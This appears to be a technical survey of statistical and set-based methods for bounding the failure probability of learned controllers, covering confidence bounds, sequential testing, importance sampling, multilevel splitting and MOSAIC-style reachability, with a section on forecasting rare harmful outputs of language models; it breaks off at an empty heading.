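In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but very different amounts of evidence. The difference shows in the upper bound on the failure probability, which at 95% confidence is 26% after 10 safe landings and 1.5% after 200.

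These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of p that solves

P(K or fewer failures in N runs) = δ,

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The bound is too low only if the test happens to produce a count so small that, at the true p, a count that low or lower has a probability below δ. This occurs in less than 5% of tests, for every p and every N. The confidence level thus describes how often the procedure works over repeated tests. It is not the probability that a particular policy satisfies its bound. Jiang and Yang calculate a probability of that kind with Bayesian statistics, which requires a prior distribution for p.

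With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This is about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The bound is about 4.7/N after one failure, 6.3/N after two and 17/N after ten, when failures are rare.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

p ≤ K/N + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

It is also valid for every N, but it is much looser when failures are rare. These are the 95% upper bounds after N runs without a failure:

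| Runs | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.39% |

Hoeffding's margin does not depend on the number of failures, so it is wider than necessary for a policy that rarely fails, whose outcomes vary little from run to run. Even for moderate probabilities, Hoeffding needs many more runs than Clopper-Pearson. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that estimating a probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes at most 9,701 runs with Clopper-Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding.

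Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of other bounded quantities. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses it to bound how often a system applies the actions that a learned policy proposes.

The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unreliable here. Its width is calculated from the variation between outcomes, so it is zero after a test without failures. In *An Evaluation of Estimation Techniques for Probabilistic Verification*, Vasileva and Zuliani avoid a zero width by setting the standard deviation to 1/N², where N is the number of runs. For a fixed test of 1,000 runs without failures, the 95% interval would end at about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly 50,000 times lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound and has no comparable guarantee.

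A failure count also excludes near misses. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, instead measure each run's safety margin, such as the smallest distance between a car and the wall, and study the worst part of the margin's distribution. The zero-failure rule extends to margins. At 95% confidence, the chance that a new run has a smaller margin than all N previous runs is at most about 3/N. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) uses the worst values from a set of simulated runs in this way and reports that a learned controller violates its constraints with probability at most 10⁻⁴, at 99.9999% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, this bound requires about 138,000 runs.

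### The cost of precision

An upper bound can be enough to approve a policy, but comparing two policies or calculating an expected number of accidents requires an estimate of p itself. The variance of K/N is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing its square root by p gives the relative standard error e, and solving for N gives

N = (1 − p)/(p·e²).

Estimating a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p runs, enough to see about 100 failures. That is about 10,000 runs if p is 1%, and about 10⁸ if p is 10⁻⁶. If each run took a hundredth of a second, 10⁸ runs would take more than 11 days on one processor. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

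Merely showing that the failure probability p is at most 10⁻⁶ takes about three million runs, if none of them fails. Runs can proceed in parallel, but for very rare failures testers often use methods such as importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards.

### Stopping a test early

A tester who only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold can often stop sooner. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test requires an acceptable failure probability p₀ and a higher, unacceptable one p₁. Either verdict is tolerable if the true value lies between them, in the range called the indifference region.

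The test keeps a running score L that starts at zero:

- After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀), which is positive.
- After a success, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.

The score L is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under p₁ than under p₀. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the two stopping boundaries. The tester rejects the policy when L reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and accepts it when L falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the intended chance of rejecting an acceptable policy and β is the intended chance of accepting an unacceptable one. These boundaries are approximations, but Legay and Delahaye report that the two actual error rates never add up to more than α + β.

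Suppose p₀ is 0.1%, p₁ is 1%, and α and β are both 5%. A failure adds 2.303, a success subtracts 0.00905, and the boundaries are 2.944 and −2.944. The test accepts the policy after 326 runs without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 581 runs, and two failures within the first 185 runs lead to rejection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential methods saved 25% to 35% of the simulations in comparisons between robot policies.

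Early stopping is valid only if the error calculation accounts for it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many runs it takes to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. Each number is correct for a test whose length is fixed in advance. But if a tester starts with 45 runs, extends the test to 77 if there has been a failure, and extends it again to 105 if there have been at least two, a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has three chances to pass. It passes in about 17.6% of tests instead of the intended 10%.

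Many verification programs have a similar flaw. They compute an interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough, but an interval can be narrow because the results so far have been unusually favourable. Of the ten tools in Budde and colleagues' survey that let the user choose the precision, only two used a sound method by default. A safe alternative is to calculate the worst-case number of runs beforehand. A tester can also make a rough estimate first, use it to choose the number of runs in the main test, and divide the permitted error δ between the two stages.

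### The running example with disturbances

The policy in the running example halves the state, so the disturbed version follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), with each w(t) uniform on [−0.6, 0.6]. Starting from |x(0)| ≤ 0.1, the largest possible value of |x| is

- 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 at step 1
- 0.325 + 0.6 = 0.925 at step 2
- 0.4625 + 0.6 = 1.0625 at step 3.

Failure means |x| > 1, so it first becomes possible at step 3. Its probability from x(0) = 0.1 has an exact value. Substituting each step into the next gives

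x(3) = 0.0125 + 0.25w(0) + 0.5w(1) + w(2).

The three disturbances are a random point in a cube with sides of 1.2 and a volume of 1.728. To exceed 1, all three must be close to 0.6. Let aᵢ be the amount by which w(i) falls short of 0.6. Then x(3) = 1.0625 − (0.25a₀ + 0.5a₁ + a₂), and the run fails when

0.25a₀ + 0.5a₁ + a₂ < 0.0625.

This condition cuts a small pyramid from one corner of the cube, with edges of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 along the three axes. Its volume is one sixth of their product, or 0.000326, which is 0.0188% of the cube. Runs can also fail by falling below −1, since the lowest reachable value is −1.0375. These failures occupy a pyramid at the opposite corner, with edges of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375, which is another 0.0041% of the cube. The failure probability by step 3 is therefore about 0.0229%, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

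A test of 1,000 runs from this start has a (1 − 0.000229)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80% chance of producing no failures. The tester would then correctly report a failure probability of at most 0.3%. But no sound method could call the system safe, because some runs do fail, such as the one with all three disturbances set to 0.6. A tester would need about 13,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and about 436,000 to estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

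### Distributions and independent runs

Changing the disturbance distribution can greatly change the failure probability, even if the policy and the set W of allowed disturbances stay the same. Suppose that each disturbance in the running example is either −0.6 or 0.6, with equal probability. Three disturbances of the same sign now always cause a failure, and this happens in a quarter of all runs. The failure probability by step 3 therefore rises from about 0.02% to 25%.

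GS and colleagues tested a simulated robot that has to reach a goal while keeping its total penalty for safety violations below a limit. They counted a run as a failure if it missed either requirement. In 10,000 runs per setting, one policy failed 2.9% of the time without noise, 25.2% with uniform noise in its observations, and 38.9% with Gaussian noise at the same nominal level. More runs cannot show whether any of these noise distributions resembles the noise in real operation.

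The binomial formula also requires independent runs. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every run and draw a new start and new noise. Repeating old starts adds much less information. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026), a robot policy had to put an aubergine in a basket from 24 fixed simulated configurations. It succeeded from 15 of them, and from 14 when Jia repeated the same test. The difference came from rounding on the graphics processor. Treating the two tests as 48 independent runs would greatly overstate the evidence about other configurations.

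### Policies chosen by their test results

Training produces a series of policies, and developers often keep the one that performs best. This makes sense because performance can rise and fall repeatedly during training, as Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*. They also note that estimates from training data tend to be optimistic. Using the same runs both to choose the policy and to bound its failure probability is a problem for a safety claim.

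Suppose that 100 saved policies each fail 5% of the time, and a developer tests each of them on 100 independent runs. Each policy has a 0.6% chance of completing all its runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one policy does so is about 45%. The developer would probably choose that policy and report a failure probability of at most 3% at 95% confidence, although the true probability is 5%.

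One remedy is to correct for the number of tests. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) tests many candidate policies and lowers each test's permitted error to keep the error for the whole group within δ. For M independent tests, each may have an error of up to 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M). With 100 policies, this raises the upper bound on failure probability after 100 runs without a failure from 3% to 7.3%, which is consistent with the true probability of 5%.

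The other remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh runs. Jia split the 24 configurations in half, used one half to choose a version of a repaired policy, and then evaluated that version on the other half. The chosen version succeeded in 18 of 36 held-out runs, compared with 17 of 36 for the original policy it had learned to imitate.

Even with fresh runs, retraining after every failed test can weaken the statistical guarantee. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, add the failing cases to the training set, retrain the policy and restart the test from scratch. If no run fails, they conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%, which requires 459 failure-free runs in a fixed test. Each restart gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass, so the 1% error rate applies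 only to each attempt. The error rate for the whole process can be higher unless the test corrects for the number of attempts.

### Average and worst starting states

When the starting state is random, the estimate is an average over starting states. In the running example, the failure probability by step 3 ranges from 1.93 × 10⁻⁴ at x(0) = 0 to 2.29 × 10⁻⁴ at either end of the initial set, with an average of 2.05 × 10⁻⁴. The average describes individual starting states well here only because their failure probabilities are so similar.

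An average failure probability can hide failures concentrated in a small region of starting states, as Curcio and colleagues' work on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables, illustrates. They began with a region from which a simpler linear controller is provably safe, under assumptions about the model. They then trained a neural policy and enlarged the region to 224 times its original volume. When test starts are drawn uniformly from the enlarged region, only about one run in 224 begins in the original one. A policy that crashed from every start in the original region could therefore still have an average failure probability below 1%. Curcio and colleagues ruled this out by testing the original region separately, where they also found no failures.

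A tester can bound the failure probability for one start by fixing that start and drawing only the disturbances at random. Testing several starts this way requires a correction for the number of tests. The results still give no bound for the starts in between, unless the tester knows something about how quickly the failure probability can change from one start to another.

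## Sampling methods for rare failures

Direct sampling requires many simulations even for moderately rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails in about 0.036% of runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 simulations. Rare-event methods simulate failures more often than they naturally occur, or approach them in stages, and then correct the estimate for the original distribution.

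### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the starts and disturbances from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the policy fails more often. Each failing run then counts as its weight instead of as 1:

weight = P(τ)/Q(τ)

Here τ is the run's whole sequence of random draws, P is its probability density under the original distribution, and Q is its density under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of the failing runs' weights divided by the total number of runs, N. If the proposal makes a particular crash 50 times as likely, each occurrence of that crash has a weight of 1/50.

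These two effects cancel on average. The expected contribution of one run is

Σ Q(τ)·P(τ)/Q(τ) = Σ P(τ) = p,

where both sums cover the sequences that lead to failure (they are integrals if the draws are continuous). The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that Q is positive for every failing sequence that can occur under P.

If the draws are independent from step to step, the weight is a product of one ratio per step, so weights can become very uneven in long runs. The policy and the system's equation cancel out of the ratio because they are the same under both distributions. The tester must compute both densities but can treat the simulator as a black box.

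In the disturbed running example, about 0.0229% of runs starting from x(0) = 0.1 fail by step 3, either upwards because all three disturbances are close to 0.6 or downwards because all three are close to −0.6. Suppose the proposal draws all three disturbances from [0.3, 0.6] with probability 1/2, and otherwise draws all three from [−0.6, −0.3]. The original density is 1/1.2³ ≈ 0.579, and the proposal's density in each of the two smaller cubes is 0.5/0.3³ ≈ 18.5, so every run has a weight of 1/32. About 0.733% of runs now fail, and dividing by 32 gives the original 0.0229%. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 13,500 runs, compared with 436,000 for direct sampling.

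### What makes a good proposal

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its original probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. But constructing this proposal requires knowing p.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of any other proposal into two parts. If a share r of the proposal's runs fail, the squared relative standard error is

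(1/N)·[(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large when few runs fail. In the second term, D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. D is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor.

The coin-toss proposal has D = 0, so its only weakness is that fewer than 1% of its runs fail. A tighter proposal could draw from the smallest box that encloses the upward failures and the smallest box that encloses the downward ones. One run in six would then fail, but upward failures would have 4.6 times the weight of downward ones. The first term would be 5 and the second about 2.5, so reaching a 10% standard error would take about 750 runs.

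### Learning where failures occur

Both proposals for the running example rely on knowing where the failures are. For a real policy, a program usually has to find them. The cross-entropy method does this with a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Select the runs that came closest to failure, for example the top tenth.
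3. Adjust the proposal to make such runs more likely, taking their weights into account.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs actually fail.

Simple versions choose each disturbance without considering the system's current state. Later methods train a neural network to choose disturbances based on that state, much as reinforcement learning trains a policy.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested such a method on a car turning left at an intersection. The true crash probability was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so direct sampling would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. With the learned proposal controlling another car, 75% of runs ended in a crash, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 runs. The estimate was still rough, with a mean of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ and a standard deviation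 of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ over five repetitions.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two estimators of this kind. The policy-gradient estimator adjusts the proposal directly from complete runs, while the value-based estimator first learns the probability of failure from each state. The test system was a pendulum that a simple controller balances upright for 20 steps against random torques, with a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the best configuration of the policy-gradient method had an average error of 10%, compared with 103% for direct sampling. The reference value came from five million direct runs, which would contain only about 100 failures, so it has a standard error of about 10% itself. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the best estimator is more accurate than that.

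If each simulation takes a lot of computation, most of them can be replaced by a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts which conditions lead to failure. The method in Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, chooses new simulations where the surrogate is uncertain, along the predicted boundary of the failure region, and inside that region. On three artificial problems, it converged in under 1,000 evaluations and was more accurate than direct sampling and an older adaptive method, which both used several orders of magnitude more evaluations.

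Moss and colleagues also applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. The network failed in 571 of their 999 evaluations, whereas direct sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimate counts the failures that the surrogate predicts on a grid of 500 × 500 points, so any error in the surrogate affects the estimate. With 12 variables instead of two, a grid of the same resolution would have more than 10³² points.

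*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two learned sampling methods found failures in a commercial autonomous truck system where direct sampling had found none. This is evidence of successful falsification, which is easier than estimating a failure probability.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, divides a rare failure into a series of more common events. To hit a wall, a drone must first come within ten metres of it, then within five, and so on. The failure probability is the chance of reaching the first level multiplied by the chance of reaching each further level given the one before. A probability of 10⁻⁶ could be the product of six factors of 0.1.

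The program starts with N ordinary runs and sets the first level so that a tenth of them reach it. It copies those runs and makes small random changes to their disturbances, keeping a change only if the run still reaches the level. An acceptance rule ensures that the new runs follow the original distribution, restricted to runs that reach the level. The program then sets the next level so that a tenth of these runs reach it, and repeats the process until the level reaches failure.

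If the runs at each level were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a squared relative standard error of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and the product of six factors would have about 54/N. A 10% relative standard error would therefore take 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. In practice, the method needs more runs because modified copies resemble the runs they came from, and the program may have to modify a copy many times to make it sufficiently different.

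*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a smooth penalty. At each stage, the method multiplies a run's density by exp(−βd), where d is the margin by which the run avoids failure and β increases from stage to stage. The smooth penalty lets the program use gradients to move runs towards failure. A neural network also transforms the distribution at each stage into an approximately standard Gaussian, which makes the ratios between stages easier to estimate.

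They compared the methods on several systems, using the same number of simulations for each method on a given problem. In the MountainCar task, an underpowered car must climb a hill. The rockets had to land on a pad despite gusts that 100 variables describe, and two neural policies drove a racing car on random tracks using camera images. The last three columns give the mean squared relative error over ten trials:

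| System | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.241 | 0.542 | 0.095 |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.104 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.087 | 1.021 | 0.229 |
| WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.122 |

Direct sampling would need about 108 times as many runs to match neural bridge sampling for Rocket 1, but only 2.6 times as many for MountainCar. In theory, the advantage grows roughly in proportion to 1/(p·(ln p)²) as the failure probability p decreases.

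Ordinary splitting did worse than direct sampling on MountainCar, where the failures occupy a thin, curved region that is hard to explore through small random changes. The MountainCar policy had a formal proof that it would complete the task from a range of positions if the car started at rest. The failures appeared once Sinha and colleagues added a small random initial speed. The two racing policies had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one was more than twice as likely to fail badly.

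### Missed failure regions

An importance-sampling estimate can be too low and still look precise. Suppose a tester of the running example knows only about upward failures and draws every disturbance from [0.3, 0.6]. Each run has a weight of 1/64, about 1.2% of runs fail, and the estimate converges to 0.0188%, which is 18% below the true value of 0.0229%. After 100,000 runs, the calculated standard error is less than 3% of the estimate, so the true value lies more than seven standard errors away. The standard error does not reflect the missing failures because it is calculated only from the weights of observed runs, and the proposal never produces a downward failure.

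Mixing in some runs from the original distribution makes the estimate unbiased again but barely changes the estimate from a typical test. If a tenth of the runs come from the original distribution, a test of 10,000 runs has only a 4% chance of including a downward failure. In the other 96% of tests, the estimate is still around 0.0188%. Each downward failure that does occur has a weight of 10 and adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, more than four times the true failure probability.

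The pendulum experiment of 2022 shows the same problem. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and a single proposal tended to find only one side. These are the average errors as a fraction of the true probability, for torques from a continuous range:

| Method | One proposal | Two proposals | Four proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Policy gradient | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
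| Value-based | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

With one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were on average 51% too low, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Because the estimates varied so little, repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. With two proposals, each concentrated on a different side, and the average bias fell to 4%.

One safeguard is therefore to use several proposals. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of proposals and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. But extra proposals help only if one of them covers the failure region that the others miss.

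A common diagnostic is the effective sample size of the failing runs, which is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. A hundred failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has 99 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 4, a clear warning. A high value is much less informative because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the observed weights cannot be used to certify coverage of failures that have not appeared. In the one-sided example, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is as high as possible.

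The average weight of all runs, including safe ones, should be close to 1 if the proposal covers everything the original distribution can produce. In the one-sided example it is 1/64, so the proposal leaves out about 98% of the original distribution. The average weight does not show whether the omitted part contains failures.

A tester can also compare the method with direct sampling on an easier version of the problem, for example by counting near misses as failures. Xu and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline caused many crashes at the intersection, but its probability estimate was almost zero in every repetition. They suspect that the baseline explored only some of the ways to crash. Its estimate was also near zero in a milder scenario where the true crash probability was 6.3%, an error that 100 direct runs would almost certainly have exposed. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than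 failing it, because a failure region that matters only at the stricter threshold may not show up at the milder one.

### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

Weighted failures do not follow a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to them. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a replacement for a system with random starting states. Their program first learns where failures are likely. It then draws a share α of the starts from that region and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

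Z + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/N) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the runs' contributions, counting safe runs as zero.

The guarantee requires N independent draws from a fixed mixture, with densities the program can compute. It therefore does not cover methods that keep changing the proposal and reuse all their runs in the final estimate. The guarantee remains valid if the program has missed a failure region, because the last term allows for rare runs with the largest possible weight.

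This protection limits how small the bound can be. At 95% confidence, the last term is at least 8.6/N even if no run fails, whereas direct sampling without failures gives a bound of about 3/N.

The certificate is more useful when failures are common enough for the variance term to dominate. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a conventionally controlled quadrotor with 12 state variables and a failure probability of about 0.0137. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from direct sampling.

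### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model may answer billions of queries after release, while its developers test it on perhaps a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from such small tests to the risk after release. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. This corresponds to a controller's failure probability from one fixed starting state. A query can have a small elicitation probability even if the model has never misbehaved in response to it, so a test without failures still contains information about risk.

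The method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and takes the ten highest scores. It fits a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending this line gives a forecast for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. On the fitted line, it is multiplied by two thirds again for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for the worst of 100,000.

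Jones and colleagues tested the extrapolation method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The extrapolation method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, less than half as often as the simpler method (72%).

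The forecasts depend on the assumption that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard limits for extreme values, and that the test already reaches this tail. Jones and colleagues support the choice of Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but they do not prove it. A test of 1,000 queries could also easily miss a type of query that occurs once in 50,000 and always succeeds, just as a proposal can miss a failure region. The line would then not account for these queries. The forecasts also assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which may not hold for attackers who adapt to the model.

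Very small elicitation probabilities are also hard to measure. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the language model. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires repeated sampling, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as an alternative that takes less compute. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already applied importance sampling to random inputs.

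Yang and colleagues apply it to the random choices a model makes while answering a fixed input. They train a copy of the model, with slightly altered weights, to produce the rare event more often without straying too far from the original model's behaviour. In the setting that was easiest to check, the events were appearances of particular words or word fragments, chosen because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities accurately by another method. For such events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation for training. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

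## Methods that combine set bounds and probability

Some methods attach probabilities to boxes and prove an upper bound on the failure probability. Others simulate some runs and use them to estimate a set that encloses the rest. A 99% guarantee of the first kind means that the system fails with probability at most 1%, whereas in the second kind the 1% can be the chance that the sample was misleading and the enclosure is wrong.

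### Boxes as states of a decision process

The recursion for p(s, k), the probability of failing within k steps, follows a single starting state s. MOSAIC, the algorithm that Bacci and Parker built on this recursion, replaces s with a box, so one calculation covers infinitely many starts. It applies to policies that choose from a finite list of actions, in systems where chance enters only through faults in carrying them out. The algorithm has three stages:

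1. Split each box until the policy picks the same action everywhere in each piece.
2. For each piece and each possible fault, use interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains every next state.
3. Treat the new boxes in the same way, stopping at step k or when a box touches the unsafe set.

In the first stage, the program adds to the network a layer whose output is negative exactly where the policy picks a given action, then computes bounds on this output over the box. The policy picks that action throughout the box if the upper bound is negative, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is positive. Otherwise, the program halves the box and repeats the check on each half.

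The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which each state offers several choices and each choice leads to further states with known probabilities. The states here are boxes, and the choice is which piece of the box contains the system's actual state. Nothing in the model determines this, so the program assumes the worst piece:

- P(B, k) = 1 if the box B touches the unsafe set.
- P(B, k) = 0 if B is safe and k = 0.
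- Otherwise, P(B, k) is the largest value, over the pieces of B, of the average of P(B′, k−1) over the possible next boxes B′, weighted by their probabilities.

P(B, k) is an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in B. Any state s in B lies in one of the pieces, where the policy picks a single action, and each possible fault leads from s to a state inside the corresponding next box. If P(B′, k−1) bounds the failure probability from every state in each next box B′, then the weighted average for that piece bounds the failure probability from s, and the maximum over all pieces is at least as large as that average.

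The probability in this guarantee comes only from the system's random behaviour. The program computes the bound without sampling, so the result has no confidence level. The proof applies to the model, including its stated fault probabilities.

### A two-step example

Suppose a cart at position x drifts 0.3 to the right at every step, and the unsafe set is x > 1. The policy pushes the cart 0.6 to the left when x is zero or more and does nothing when x is negative. Each push independently has a 1% chance of having no effect. The starting box is [0.2, 0.6] and the horizon is two steps.

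The policy pushes everywhere in the starting box. If the push works, the cart moves 0.3 to the left, which gives the box [−0.1, 0.3]. If it has no effect, the cart drifts to [0.5, 0.9].

From [−0.1, 0.3], failure at the next step is impossible. The program splits this box at zero because the policy behaves differently on the two sides, but even the largest value, 0.3, can only drift to 0.6. From [0.5, 0.9], a working push leads back to [0.2, 0.6], while another fault leads to [0.8, 1.2], which touches the unsafe set. The bound for this box with one step left is therefore 0.01, and the bound for the starting box is

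0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The true failure probability is 0.0001 for starts above 0.4, where two faults carry the cart past 1, and zero for all other starts. Splitting the starting box at 0.4 makes the bounds match these probabilities exactly. Two faults take [0.2, 0.4] to [0.8, 1.0], which is safe, so the bound for that half falls to zero.

Interval reachability alone would return "unknown" for the whole starting box, and a search would find a real failing run. Direct sampling would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and this result would apply only to one starting state or to an average over starting states.

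### Results for the pendulum and the cartpole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum with two state variables and a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) with four. Both policies had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 20% chance of executing twice. The longest horizon they managed was seven steps.

For the pendulum, the bound was zero in part of the starting region, which proves that no sequence of faults causes a failure from there within seven steps. Fifty rounds of splitting lowered the bounds elsewhere and showed more areas where the bound was zero. For the cartpole, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the starting region.

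The pendulum calculation took roughly 50 minutes and produced about 160,000 boxes at first and 225,000 after the splitting. The cartpole calculation took roughly 30 minutes and produced about 75,000. Much of this growth is inherent in the method, because with two possible outcomes per action, even a box that never needs splitting has 2⁷ = 128 descendants after seven steps.

### Policies that choose at random

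Many reinforcement learning methods train policies that assign a probability to each action and then draw one at random. For such policies, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) computes lower and upper limits on each action's probability within a box, and splits the box until every action's limits differ by at most a chosen threshold. Splitting until the policy behaves identically throughout a box does not work here, because the probabilities can vary continuously with the state.

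The recursion then uses the worst-case probabilities within these limits. Suppose the policy turns left with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise turns right. If the bounds on the probability of later failure are 1% after a left turn and 10% after a right turn, the worst case is a right turn with probability 0.4, the highest allowed. The overall bound is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

They also replaced boxes with octagons, which limit sums and differences of variables as well as the variables themselves. To save time, the program could merge a new shape into an earlier one that contained it. These are some of the bounds, with run times in minutes:

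| System | Steps | Shape | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Box | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagon | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Box | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Box | Yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagon | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Box | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

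In the bouncing-ball task, the policy must hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. The bounds of 0.63 and 0 are for the same policy and the same starts, so the 0.63 comes entirely from the looseness of the boxes. Like an "unknown" verdict, a high bound on the failure probability therefore doesn't show that the policy fails often.

More flexible shapes did not always help. On the cruise-control task, Bacci and Parker also tried polyhedra with sides chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries, but with merging, the bound rose to 0.47. They suspect that these shapes grouped large areas of the state space together and eventually overlapped the unsafe set.

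### Collision avoidance between aircraft

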